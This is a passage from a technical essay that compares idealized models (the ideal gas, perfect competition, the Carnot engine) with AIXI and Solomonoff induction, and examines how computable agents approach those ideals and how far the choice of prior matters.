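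The corrected formula also fails here. If the sliding coefficient for the same surfaces is 0.4, the formula gives an acceleration of 0.15g, which is correct for a block that someone has nudged but not for an identical block that nobody has touched. No single value of μ gives the correct acceleration for both blocks.

### From the ideal gas to real ones

The ideal gas law comes from adding up collisions with a wall. A box of length L holds N molecules of mass m. A molecule that moves toward the end wall at speed v bounces back at the same speed, which gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. It returns after a time 2L/v, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure P = Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v². Temperature measures the energy of this motion through the relation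 m⟨v²⟩ = kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This gives PV = NkT, or PV = nRT when n counts the molecules in moles.

The sum is this simple because no molecule affects any other. Physicists put the interactions back with the virial series, which corrects the law in powers of the density n/V:

$$Z=\frac{PV}{nRT}=1+B(T)\,\frac{n}{V}+C(T)\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2+\cdots$$

Z is 1 for an ideal gas. B reflects interactions between pairs of molecules, and C reflects interactions among three. In a thin gas, three molecules are rarely close together, so the B term dominates and the error is proportional to the density.

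Van der Waals's equation gives B = b − a/(RT). The size of the molecules raises the pressure, their attraction lowers it, and the attraction matters more in a cold gas. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Second Virial Coefficient & van der Waals Equation* derives the same expression from molecules with hard cores and a weak attraction that fades quickly with distance. The centers of two molecules cannot come closer than one diameter, so each molecule keeps the centers of others out of a sphere with eight times its own volume. Each exclusion involves two molecules, so b is four times the volume of the molecules. In *The equation of state for gases and liquids*, van der Waals (1910) recalled his surprise at this, since he had expected to subtract just the molecules' own volume.

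Measured densities show how large the deviations are. *A Reference Equation of State for the Thermodynamic Properties of Nitrogen* (Span, Lemmon and colleagues, 2000) tabulates nitrogen's density with an uncertainty of about 0.01 to 0.02 percent at the pressures used here. *A New Equation of State for Carbon Dioxide* (Span and Wagner, 1996) covers carbon dioxide. The table below gives Z calculated from these densities, and the error from using the ideal gas law to calculate pressure from density. Atmospheric pressure is about 0.1 megapascals (MPa), and 300 K is the temperature of a warm room.

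| Gas | Temperature | Pressure | Z | Error of the ideal gas law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 300 K | 0.1 MPa | 0.9998 | +0.02% |
| Nitrogen | 300 K | 5 MPa | 0.997 | +0.3% |
| Nitrogen | 300 K | 8 MPa | 1.0003 | −0.03% |
| Nitrogen | 300 K | 25 MPa | 1.097 | −9% |
| Carbon dioxide | 300 K | 0.1 MPa | 0.995 | +0.5% |
| Carbon dioxide | 300 K | 1 MPa | 0.950 | +5% |
| Carbon dioxide | 350 K | 10 MPa | 0.661 | +51% |
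| Carbon dioxide | 300 K | 10 MPa | 0.220 | +350% |

For carbon dioxide at 300 K, increasing the pressure tenfold increases the error about tenfold, as the series requires. Nitrogen, however, fits the ideal gas law nearly as well at 8 MPa (about eighty times atmospheric pressure) as it does at atmospheric pressure. The size of its molecules and the attraction between them both matter at 8 MPa, but their effects nearly cancel. By 25 MPa, the effect of size is larger. Someone who tested the law only near 8 MPa would find excellent agreement and wrongly conclude that size and attraction were negligible.

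The ideal gas law fails differently in the last row, because carbon dioxide at 300 K and 10 MPa is a liquid, more than four times as dense as the law predicts. Carbon dioxide has a critical temperature of 304 K, above which no pressure will turn it into a liquid. Nitrogen's critical temperature is 126 K, so it can't be liquefied by pressure at 300 K. The virial series does not work for the liquid, because it describes small departures from a thin gas. It also works only if the forces between particles fade quickly with distance. If the interaction energy falls off as the inverse cube of the distance or more slowly, as it does between electric charges, B is infinite and the corrections take a different mathematical form.

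Van der Waals's equation is much more accurate than the ideal gas law for the dense gas at 350 K. LibreTexts' *Second Virial Coefficients* lists the critical temperature and pressure of carbon dioxide. With a and b calculated from those values, the equation gives 9.6 MPa, while the ideal gas law gives 15.1 MPa and the true pressure is 10 MPa. The error falls from 51 percent to 4 percent, even though a and b were calculated without any of the data for 350 K.

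The van der Waals equation is less accurate near the critical point. With a and b constant, it implies Z = 0.375 there for every gas, but the measured values are 0.274 for carbon dioxide and 0.289 for nitrogen. In his Nobel lecture, van der Waals said he had never expected numerical agreement with a and b constant and was astonished that people thought he had. He had already reported in his 1873 treatise that b shrinks as carbon dioxide is compressed, but in 1910 he still had no law for how it shrinks.

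Present-day reference equations are made by fitting many terms to measurements, not derived from a simple physical picture. Lemmon, Harvey and Hellmann (2026), in *Alternative Fundamental Equation of State for Fluid Carbon Dioxide*, found that their new equation performs much like the 1996 one under most conditions but gives more accurate densities for compressed gas above the critical temperature. Physicists are now refining equations that describe carbon dioxide far more accurately than van der Waals's did, although even the ideal gas law was off by only half a percent for a gas in the open air.

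### How many sellers make a competitive market

In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot modeled a market with only a few sellers, each able to affect the price. In his model, n identical firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce while taking the others' output as fixed.

Selling one more unit brings a firm the price P, but it also lowers the price slightly on all the units that the firm already sells. If q is the firm's output and P′ is the change in price per extra unit, the firm stops expanding when P − |P′|q equals its marginal cost c. Each firm has a share 1/n of total sales Q, so q = Q/n. The elasticity ε is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1 percent, so |ε| = P/(|P′|Q). Putting these together gives

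$$\frac{P-c}{P}=\frac{1}{n\,|\varepsilon|}$$

The left side is the markup, the part of the price that exceeds marginal cost. Under perfect competition it is zero.

| Number of firms | Markup if \|ε\| = 1 | Price compared with cost | Markup if \|ε\| = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 times | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 1.25 times | 10% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.05 times | 2.5% |

By these figures, six equal firms would set prices 20 percent above marginal cost, as in the earlier example, if |ε| is 1. Solow's measure of productivity can therefore be as wrong as it was in that example even without a monopoly.

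High prices prevent some sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller. As the number of firms, n, grows, the gains lost this way fall faster than the markup. If demand is a straight line and marginal cost is constant, the loss is 1/(n + 1)² of all the gains available, or 11 percent with two firms, 2.8 percent with five and 0.2 percent with twenty. The fraction is squared because adding firms reduces both the number of lost sales and the average loss on each. Perfect competition may therefore be a good approximation for a market's total gains from trade even when it is a poor guide to the price.

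The number of firms measures the distance from perfect competition only when firms compete in the way Cournot described. A well-run cartel of twenty firms charges what a monopolist would, while two firms that compete by setting prices, as in the Bertrand model, undercut each other down to marginal cost if they have the same costs and enough capacity. The simple formula also fails when firms differ in size, since a firm with half the market has more influence over the price than one with a twentieth.

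### Large economies without assumed prices

In Cournot's model, sellers can influence the price, but buyers take it as given. Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that competitive prices can emerge from bargaining in which anyone can make a deal with anyone else.

Debreu and Scarf's theorem concerns the core, the set of outcomes that no group of traders can improve on by trading only their own goods among themselves. Border proves in *Core of a replica economy* that competitive outcomes lie in the core under very weak conditions. In a small economy, many other outcomes do too. According to HET Website's *The Continuum Economy*, the economist Francis Edgeworth conjectured that these other outcomes drop out of the core as the number of traders grows, and Debreu and Scarf made this precise by adding exact copies of the original traders.

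In a small example, Ann owns 9 apples and 1 loaf of bread, and Bob owns 1 apple and 9 loaves. Each person's satisfaction is √(apples × loaves), so both start at 3. If they trade efficiently, Ann ends up with t apples and t loaves, and Bob has the other 10 − t of each. Neither will accept less than 3, so with only two people the core includes every t from 3 to 7. The competitive outcome is t = 5, where one apple trades for one loaf.

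If there is a second Ann and a second Bob, and each Ann gets only 4, both Anns and one Bob could leave together with 19 apples and 11 loaves. Their satisfaction in the old arrangement adds up to 4 + 4 + 6 = 14, but with these goods they can reach a total of √(19 × 11) ≈ 14.46 and divide it so that all three gain. Groups like this eliminate every t below 4.46, and groups with two Bobs and one Ann eliminate every t above 5.54. With ten Anns and ten Bobs, the core runs from 4.92 to 5.08, and with a hundred of each, it runs from 4.99 to 5.01.

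Starr (2010) states the general theorem that an allocation that stays in the core however many copies join must be a competitive equilibrium. The theorem assumes that everyone starts with some of every good and that preferences are continuous, leave people always wanting more of something, and strictly favor mixtures over extremes. Under such conditions, everyone of the same type gets the same treatment in the core, which is why a single number t can describe the example.

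The 1963 theorem does not give a rate of convergence. In the example, the distance from the competitive outcome falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of copies, and Debreu proved in 1975 that this holds for almost all starting endowments when preferences are smooth. Between the two results, Robert Aumann showed that the core and the competitive outcomes coincide exactly in a market with a continuum of traders. The finite results are more informative about real markets for the reason Norton gives, which is that they describe how large economies behave without requiring an infinite one.

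The theorem also applies only if each trader's share of the economy shrinks as the economy grows, so the number of traders alone doesn't show how competitive the economy is. Suppose that the number of Anns increases but a single Bob owns all the extra bread that the copies of Bob would have brought. However many Anns arrive, the core still includes the outcome in which every Ann gets 3, the same as she had before trading, and Bob takes the whole gain.

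### Markets in which nobody knows what others will pay

Bargainers in the core know enough about one another to find every profitable deal, but real buyers keep the most they would pay private and have a reason to bid less. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) measures how much this matters in a double auction, where buyers submit bids, sellers submit offers, and the auctioneer picks a price at which supply equals demand.

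In a market with m buyers and m sellers, a buyer who would pay $100 might bid $90 to try to lower the price. If her bid is too low, she misses a worthwhile purchase. In a small market, her bid has a good chance of affecting the price, so the risk may be worth taking. In a large market, it almost never does, so she has little to gain from bidding far below $100.

Rustichini and colleagues proved that in a market with m traders on each side, the amount by which traders misreport is O(1/m), meaning that it is at most some constant divided by m. The market loses a share of the possible gains from trade that is O(1/m²). Doubling m therefore halves the bound on misreporting and quarters the bound on the share lost. The possible gains grow roughly in proportion to m, so the absolute loss is O(1/m). The bound on the share lost contains m² for much the same reason as in Cournot's market. Traders who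 shade their bids and offers by a small amount miss only the trades whose gain is smaller than that amount. Those trades make up a small part of the total, and each is worth little.

This speed depends on how the price is set as well as on the number of traders. The working-paper version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* compares the double auction with other mechanisms. With a dual-price mechanism, in which buyers pay one price and sellers receive another, the inefficiency is of order 1/m. With a price fixed in advance it is of order 1/√m, because chance will usually leave more willing buyers than sellers or the reverse. Going from 5 traders on each side to 500 divides the inefficiency by about 10,000 in the double auction, by 100 with dual prices and by only 10 with a fixed price. All three approach the same ideal, but a market with a fixed price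 needs far more traders before an economist can justify treating it as perfectly competitive.

The proof assumes independent private values, meaning that each trader knows what the item is worth to her, and learning another trader's value would tell her nothing about her own or anyone else's. This might suit a market for concert tickets that nobody plans to resell, but it does not suit shares in an oil company, where every trader wants to know what the others have heard. In *Price Discovery*, Satterthwaite, Williams and Zachariadis (2018) credit other economists with results for large markets with correlated or interdependent values, and study rates of convergence in both cases. They also discuss cases in which there is no symmetric equilibrium, with all buyers using one strategy and all sellers another, so a theorem about such equilibria does not apply. Laboratory markets can test whether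 people in a real double auction bid as the theorem assumes.

### An ideal that no engine resembles

The frictionless plane and the ideal gas are useful because some real systems come close to them. The Carnot engine, which the French engineer Sadi Carnot described in 1824, is useful even for engines that do not. It takes heat from a hot source, turns part of it into work and releases the rest at a lower temperature. It has no friction, and heat enters and leaves it without any difference in temperature to drive the flow. Its efficiency, the fraction of the heat that becomes work, depends only on the two absolute temperatures:

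$$\eta=1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

With steam at 800 K and cooling water at 300 K, η is 1 − 300/800 = 0.625. Out of every 1,000 joules of heat, the engine turns 625 into work and releases 375.

No engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine running between the same temperatures. Suppose one produced 700 joules of work from 1,000 joules of heat and released the other 300 to the cold side. An engineer could use 625 joules of that work to run a Carnot engine backward, which would take 375 joules of heat from the cold side and return 1,000 to the hot side. With no net heat taken from the hot side, the two engines together would have turned 75 joules of heat from the cold side entirely into work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. This argument doesn't depend on how the rival engine works, so the limit also applies to designs nobody has thought of yet.

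The Carnot engine describes real engines poorly. Heat does not flow between bodies at the same temperature, so the ideal engine would take forever to complete a cycle and would deliver no power. Engineers have to allow a temperature gap between the working fluid and both the heat source and the cooling water. With a source at 800 K and water at 300 K, the ideal efficiency is 62.5 percent. A gap of 10 K at each end reduces the best possible efficiency by 1.7 percentage points, to 1 − 310/790, or 60.8 percent. A gap of 1 K reduces it by 0.17 points. The efficiency loss shrinks in proportion to the gap, but the power also falls toward zero as the gap closes.

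In 1975, Curzon and Ahlborn calculated the efficiency of this kind of engine when it is designed for maximum power. Their formula, 1 − √(T_c/T_h), gives 39 percent for the same temperatures, much nearer to what ordinary steam power plants achieve. But this is an estimate for a simple model, and a real engine may exceed it, whereas Carnot's figure is a limit. Two temperature readings are enough to calculate that limit and to rule out a claim of 70 percent efficiency from this steam and water. Anyone who wants to use AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence would want comparing it with a real machine to be as easy.

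### What the cases share

In each of these cases, we know which quantity controls the error, how fast the error shrinks and where the result stops applying.

| Ideal | Control parameter | How the error shrinks | Where the result fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frictionless plane | μ/tan θ | In proportion, when small | Static friction holds the block |
| Ideal gas | Density, at a given temperature | In proportion, when small | The gas liquefies, or forces reach too far |
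| Perfect competition, Cournot | Number of equal firms | Markup as 1/n | Firms collude or compete in another way |
| Perfect competition, Debreu–Scarf | Copies of each trader | Usually as 1/(number of copies) | One trader keeps a large share |
| Perfect competition, double auction | Traders on each side | Share of gains lost as 1/m² | Values are not independent and private, unless a further proof covers them |
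| Carnot engine | Temperature gaps between engine and surroundings | Lost efficiency in proportion to the gaps | The device does not run on heat |

Physicists and economists found the limits in the last column by working with a fuller theory or by looking at real gases, blocks and markets. No one could tell from PV = nRT alone that carbon dioxide will turn into a liquid, or from g sin θ that a block might stay where it is. The fuller theory could be false, as van der Waals's was, and still give a good estimate of how far to trust the simpler one.

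## Whether computable agents approach AIXI

We know roughly how fast real gases and markets approach their ideals. For AIXI, the natural quantity to vary is computing power. To draw conclusions about real machines from AIXI, we would like a series of programs, each with more time and memory than the last, whose behavior approaches AIXI's at a known rate.

AIXI both predicts and plans, and the difficulties begin with prediction. Solomonoff induction, the predictive part of AIXI, uses the Solomonoff prior to predict a sequence without acting on it.

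### Putnam's argument against a universal predictor

A predictor receives a sequence one bit at a time and outputs a probability for each next bit. It succeeds on a sequence if the probability it gives to the correct bit approaches 1. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no predictor that is itself a program can succeed on every sequence a program can produce. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to set out a formal logic of induction. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of the proof.

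For any computable predictor, we can build a bit sequence by running the predictor at each step and making the next bit the one it assigns the lower probability, or 0 in a tie. For example, the predictor might use Laplace's rule, which assigns a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1 after n bits containing k ones.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the predictor gave to that bit |
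|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |

The procedure first produces 0101 and keeps alternating forever. Most people would see the pattern within a few bits, but the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so a program can print it by running the predictor and outputting the opposite of each prediction.

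A programmer could add a test for alternating bits, but the improved predictor is still a program, and the same procedure gives a different sequence that defeats it. The argument requires only that the predictor always gives an answer in a finite time.

We can measure the failure by logarithmic loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the predictor gave to the bit that came up. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and zero for a probability of 1. Over the four bits in the table, the predictor loses log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, which is worse than the 4 bits it would lose by giving every bit a probability of 1/2. On a sequence built in this way, the predictor loses at least 1 bit on every prediction, so its total loss grows without limit. The program that generates the sequence could have predicted it with zero loss.

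### The Solomonoff–Levin way round

One candidate for a universal predictor is a weighted average of all computable predictors, with more weight on those that predict well. If a predictor starts with weight w, the average gives every sequence at least w times the probability that this predictor gives it. The average's total loss therefore exceeds the predictor's by at most −log₂ w bits. For a starting weight of 1/8, the limit is 3 bits, however long the sequence becomes.

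Sterkenburg points out that this guarantee holds even if the world is not computable. Any prediction method that people can use must be computable, and the average does almost as well as the best of these methods. But by Putnam's argument, the average itself is not computable, so people cannot use it. As with AIXI's equation, this is because no program can tell which programs will run forever without producing further output.

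Solomonoff, and more rigorously the mathematician Leonid Levin, avoided this problem by including the programs that get stuck. Putnam's procedure has to wait for the predictor's answer before it can do the opposite, so it stalls if the answer never comes. A program can list this larger class, and a weighted average of its members also belongs to it.

One drawback is that the probabilities of a string's continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself. For example, the prior might assign 0.25 to the string 01 but only 0.12 to 010 and 0.08 to 011. The missing 0.05 belongs to programs that print 01 and then nothing more.

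The other drawback is more serious. We can approximate the prior's value for a string from below by running more and more programs and adding the weight of each one that prints the string, so the running total never falls. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, which can rise or fall as the totals grow, so the predictions are only limit-computable. For example, after an hour the totals for 011 and 01 might be 0.04 and 0.13, which makes the probability of a 1 after 01 about 0.31. After a day they might be 0.07 and 0.15, which makes it about 0.47. If the true values are 0.08 and 0.25, the correct probability is 0.32, and the extra day made the estimate worse.

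Sterkenburg shows that this is unavoidable. If a program could approximate the predictions from below, we could show the predictor 1s until its probability for another 1 rose above 1/2, then show it a 0, and repeat. The resulting sequence would be computable, and the predictor would never succeed on it. Accepting all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods does not help, because a version of Putnam's proof applies to them too.

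In practice, someone has to stop the calculation and use the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's argument applies to it, but if no program could make that decision, nobody has a usable method.

### Solomonoff induction as an ideal for machine learning

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his predictor could still serve as a "gold standard", which practical programs would approach as they got more computing time. Sterkenburg doubts that this is informative about machine learning, because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's, given a suitable universal machine and time limit. The claim that the field is approaching his ideal would therefore be true whatever the field did.

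Sterkenburg also thinks the ideal is weak as advice. Researchers cannot use it to decide which of infinitely many Solomonoff priors to approximate, or which approximation is better in the short run. Every approximation also lacks the property that made the ideal attractive, success on every computable sequence. The only advice left is to consider as many hypotheses as possible. He would rather researchers work out what their actual methods assume and which kinds of data those assumptions suit.

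*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that the predictor is reliable because it includes every hypothesis that a computer can approximate from below, not because it prefers simple ones. Mathematicians can describe the same family of predictors as weighted averages over these hypotheses, without mentioning short programs. The proof that the predictors succeed assumes that the data come from one of these hypotheses, so it cannot show that the world favors simplicity.

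Solomonoff's ideal predictor learns every computable pattern. A large enough approximation to it will learn any pattern that a program can generate within a fixed time per bit, but every approximation misses some computable pattern, much as motion eventually stops on every real plane but never on a level frictionless one. An approximation might still predict very well on the sequences that people care about, but showing this requires evidence about those sequences, which theorems about the ideal do not provide.

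### The choice of machine and Neth's dilemma

To see how much the choice of universal Turing machine can matter, suppose that machine B can run machine A's programs after reading a 1,000-bit translation program. Each of A's programs then has an equivalent on B that is 1,000 bits longer, so B's prior gives every string at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ times the value A's prior gives it. A predictor based on B can therefore lose at most 1,000 bits more than one based on A over the entire future.

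Averaged over a million predictions, that is at most a thousandth of a bit each. But B's predictor could do no better than coin flips for the first 1,000 bits of a pattern that A's predictor gets right from the start. Sterkenburg notes that someone who can choose the machine after seeing the data can make the difference for that particular string as large as they like.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction reply that the differences between priors disappear with enough data. Any two Solomonoff priors assign probability zero to the same events, and by a standard theorem in statistics, forecasters who agree on which events have probability zero will almost surely converge when they see the same data. Defenders answer the objection that nobody can compute the prior by saying that programs can approximate it. According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Neth argued in 2023 that nobody can rely on both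 replies at once.

The reason is again Putnam's argument, which implies that every computable probability assignment gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the convergence theorem does not apply. Laplace's rule, for example, gives probability zero to the endless sequence 010101... A second forecaster could put half its starting weight on that sequence and half on Laplace's rule. After the bits 0101, it gives probability 98 percent to the next bit being 0, while Laplace's rule still gives 50 percent. Both forecasters are computable and receive the same data, but their predictions will not converge as the sequence continues.

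So convergence is guaranteed for priors that nobody can use, but not for usable approximations to them. A defender could restore convergence by accepting only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but this would exclude some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid. A defender could also say that the exact prior represents what an agent believes and that the approximations are only its calculations, but it is hard to see what would make that true of a physical machine.

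### AIXItl and its running time

An agent has to plan as well as predict. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter constructed AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that limits each program to a length of l bits and a running time of t per cycle.

AIXItl searches through programs for whole agents, rather than limiting the programs that describe the environment and then planning as AIXI does. Hutter found that an agent built the second way would be guaranteed to match only planners that search every possible future by brute force. Such planners play chess very badly when they have only a reasonable amount of time. In each cycle of AIXItl, every candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the future reward it will collect, and the program with the highest estimate is chosen. To prevent overestimates from winning, AIXItl accepts a program only if there is a proof that its estimates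 never exceed its true expected reward under AIXI's prior.

1. Before the first cycle, AIXItl writes out every string of a chosen length P and checks which ones are valid proofs that some program never exaggerates. It keeps those programs, unless they are longer than l.
2. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program does not answer in time, its estimate counts as zero.
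3. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program within these limits. The preparation takes time of order P² · 2ᴾ. Each cycle takes time of order 2ˡ · t, which doubles with each bit added to l. A limit of 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, allows about 10³⁰ programs. At a billion programs per second, one cycle would take 40 trillion years. The preparation would usually take even longer, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

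Hutter also lists gaps in the guarantee. AIXItl may pass over a program that acts well but cannot support its actions with a high estimate. Some programs never overestimate, but there is no proof of this, or only a very long one. A different program can win in each cycle, so the winner may have to continue a chess game that another program began with a different strategy. Hutter expects AIXItl's behavior to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as the limits grow, but he gives no rate.

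His example of a coded message suggests why a useful rate is hard to obtain. A common encryption method is safe only because nobody can quickly find the two prime numbers whose product is the public key. A short program can find them by trying every possibility, so AIXI needs almost no data to break the code, but the search would take a real computer far too long. The difficulty of a task for AIXI depends on how much it has to learn. For a real machine, it also depends on how long the machine has to calculate, and some tasks that require little learning would take far too long to compute.

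### How far AIXI is from being computable

In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) argued that any ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because ordinary computers cannot approach anything beyond that level, however long they run. They found that exact AIXI is not limit-computable in general.

Two problems can keep a computable agent from settling on AIXI's choice. The first is that two actions may have exactly the same value. A program that calculates the values to more and more decimal places will never find a difference or establish that there is none, so its preferred action may keep changing. The second problem applies to AIXI with an infinite horizon. Hutter's original definition counted only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues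 without further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI chooses the second action, because the reward of 1 is in a history that ends and so is not counted.

Leike and Hutter changed the definition so that every reward counts. They dealt with ties by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best.

| Version of AIXI | Result |
|---|---|
| Infinite horizon, original definition | Not limit-computable for some universal machines, even within ε |
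| Finite horizon or new definition, exact | Not computable, and at most one level above limit-computable |
| Finite horizon or new definition, within ε | Limit-computable |
| Agent that already knows its environment, within ε | Computable, if the environment never ends and is itself computable |

The margin is a minor limitation, since ε can shrink over time at any computable rate. The agent becomes incomputable when it has to consider every program as a possible environment. Planning alone does not make it incomputable, as the last row shows.

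No choice of universal machine makes AIXI computable, and the proof resembles Putnam's. If AIXI were computable, some computable environment could simulate it, give no reward as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and give a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent did something else. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its own plan. But AIXI's prior gives this environment some positive weight w, so departing from the plan would have an expected reward of at least w. AIXI would then have to depart from its own plan, which is a contradiction.

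In practice, limit-computability means that there is an anytime algorithm, which gives an answer whenever it is stopped. But nobody can tell when it has run long enough for the answer to be nearly optimal, or even be sure that the answer after a year is better than the answer after a day.

### Priors that make AIXI behave badly

The choice of universal machine changes a predictor's total log loss by at most a fixed number of bits. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such bound holds for an agent, because its actions determine what data it sees.

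Suppose that button A gives a reward of 0.02 in every cycle and button B gives 1. Leike and Hutter's method adds one extra hypothesis to an ordinary prior. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent presses A, but it never gives any reward again once the agent presses B. With their margin ε set to 0.01, the extra hypothesis gets about 99 percent of the probability. Pressing B then has an expected reward of at most 0.0099 per cycle, so the agent keeps pressing A for 0.02. The extra hypothesis and the ordinary prior make identical predictions about A, so pressing A a million times leaves the 99 percent unchanged.

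Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, and they can construct one for any computable policy. In a prediction task, it could make AIXI follow a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. Yet the new prior gives every history at least 1/200 of its original probability. Used only for prediction, it would therefore add less than 8 bits to the total log loss, but the agent with the two buttons loses 98 percent of the available reward.

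They also describe an indifference prior, which makes every action look equally good to an agent with a limited lifetime of m cycles. The machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of each program as instructions for swapping the agent's actions. All instructions are equally likely, so on average it does not matter what the agent does. This example is quite contrived, since the machine has no programs shorter than m bits and has to be designed for a particular lifetime. The dogmatic prior is more worrying because it works for an agent with an unlimited future.

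Both examples depend on AIXI exploring only when its prior makes exploration look worthwhile. An agent can instead be designed to explore even when its prior does not favor exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a modified agent whose average performance over time approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever machine defines the prior.

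That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can meet the standard by falling into a trap where every action is equally bad and no agent could do better. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. AIXI does not meet even this standard, and no agent can meet the stricter one, which drops the averaging over time and requires convergence to the best action in every computable environment.

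### AIXI as an upper bound

Hutter showed in 2002, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, that agents like AIXI are Pareto optimal. This means no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that if the environments include all computable ones, every agent has this property.

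Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action, because every agent is Pareto optimal. No rival can do better than an agent in one environment without doing worse in another. If a rival does better somewhere, the two must act differently after some history. Leike and Hutter describe a simple environment that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one the original agent would take, and 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse than the original agent in that environment.

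Genewein and colleagues rely on the other argument for treating AIXI as a bound. In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring intelligence, on a scale from 0 to 1, by the prior-weighted average reward that AIXI maximizes, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

But the result holds only when the agent and the measure use the same prior. Suppose AIXI first presses A. Another universal prior can put 99.9 percent of its weight on a world where pressing A first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. Measured with that prior, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter also showed that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, gets a nearly perfect score under some universal prior.

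Computable agents can in theory come very close to the bound. Suppose each cycle's reward counts half as much as the one before. An agent that copies AIXI for ten cycles and then acts arbitrarily will score within 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, of AIXI. If there are two possible observations per cycle, that agent is a table with only 1,023 entries. Each further cycle halves the gap and roughly doubles the table. This is the kind of convergence rate we wanted, but it does not help anyone build the agent, because no general procedure can fill in the table and confirm that the entries are right. The score is also a limited measure, since with this discounting an agent can get a nearly perfect score and be useless from the eleventh cycle on.

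AIXI is therefore an upper bound only relative to a chosen prior. The Carnot limit depends on two measurable temperatures, whereas no measurement can determine which universal machine should define AIXI's prior. AIXI's score is also incomputable, so we can't calculate it and compare it with a real agent's.

### What defenders reply

Defenders can point to a convergence rate, although it concerns data, not computing time. If a predictor that already knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most E plus a number of order √E. When E quadruples, the bound on the extra errors only roughly doubles. This result also helps AIXI learn to predict the rewards of its own behavior correctly, but it does not help AIXI learn about actions it never takes.

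There are also environments where the prior stops mattering. Leike and Hutter mention a class in which the present observation contains all the relevant history and the agent can always recover from a mistake. If an agent considers only environments of this class and plans ever further ahead, its performance converges to the best possible. Assuming that mistakes are recoverable rules out the permanent penalty that a dogmatic prior relies on, so anyone who applies the result to a real machine has to argue that the machine's mistakes will be reversible.

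The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural universal machine by asking how easily different machines simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable answer. Another approach is to require short translation programs to and from a reference machine, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, instead accept that the prior is relative. They consider functions that turn a whole number from 0 to 18 into another such number. Given that 4 becomes 4, 8 becomes 8 and 11 becomes 11, most people would say that 0 becomes 0. But a cubic formula also fits the three cases and gives 9, and among all the functions that fit, equally many give each of the 19 possible answers. Past experience with similar problems cannot settle the question, because predicting what the next problem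 will be like raises the same difficulty. Every learner therefore needs some bias that does not come from data, and Solomonoff induction is no worse than its rivals in this respect.

They propose using a machine that can access all the information the learner already has. Printing *Hamlet* takes a long program on an empty machine but a short one on a machine that stores the play. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that another predictor can do better than Solomonoff induction on such a machine only to the extent that it already contains information about the data that the machine lacks. For example, someone who knew next year's sports results could do better, but people without that knowledge could not have used the same method.

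This is a better way to choose a machine than searching for a natural one. It also weakens Sterkenburg's objection that anything counts as an approximation, if researchers specify the available information before they examine the system. But the theorem concerns prediction, so an agent that starts with false information about an action it has never tried could still avoid that action forever, as it would with a dogmatic prior.

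Wyeth and Hutter recommend a variant called reflective AIXI on computability grounds. It can consider environments that are as hard to compute as it is, including ones that contain agents like itself. It has a randomized anytime algorithm, which no one has shown for exact AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter regard it as a promising route to approximating AIXI, though they count its unlimited computing power as a serious limitation. Unlike the virial series, its anytime algorithm also provides no estimate of the remaining error.

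## Results in which the omitted feature decides the outcome

AIXI is modeled as separate from the world it acts in, but a real machine is part of its world no matter how much computing power it has. Some false assumptions, like this one, remain false even as a system gets closer to the ideal in other respects. If the answer to a question depends on what such an assumption leaves out, the model gives the wrong answer, even when the omission seems tiny. Mathematicians encountered this problem in the eighteenth century when they modeled moving fluids.

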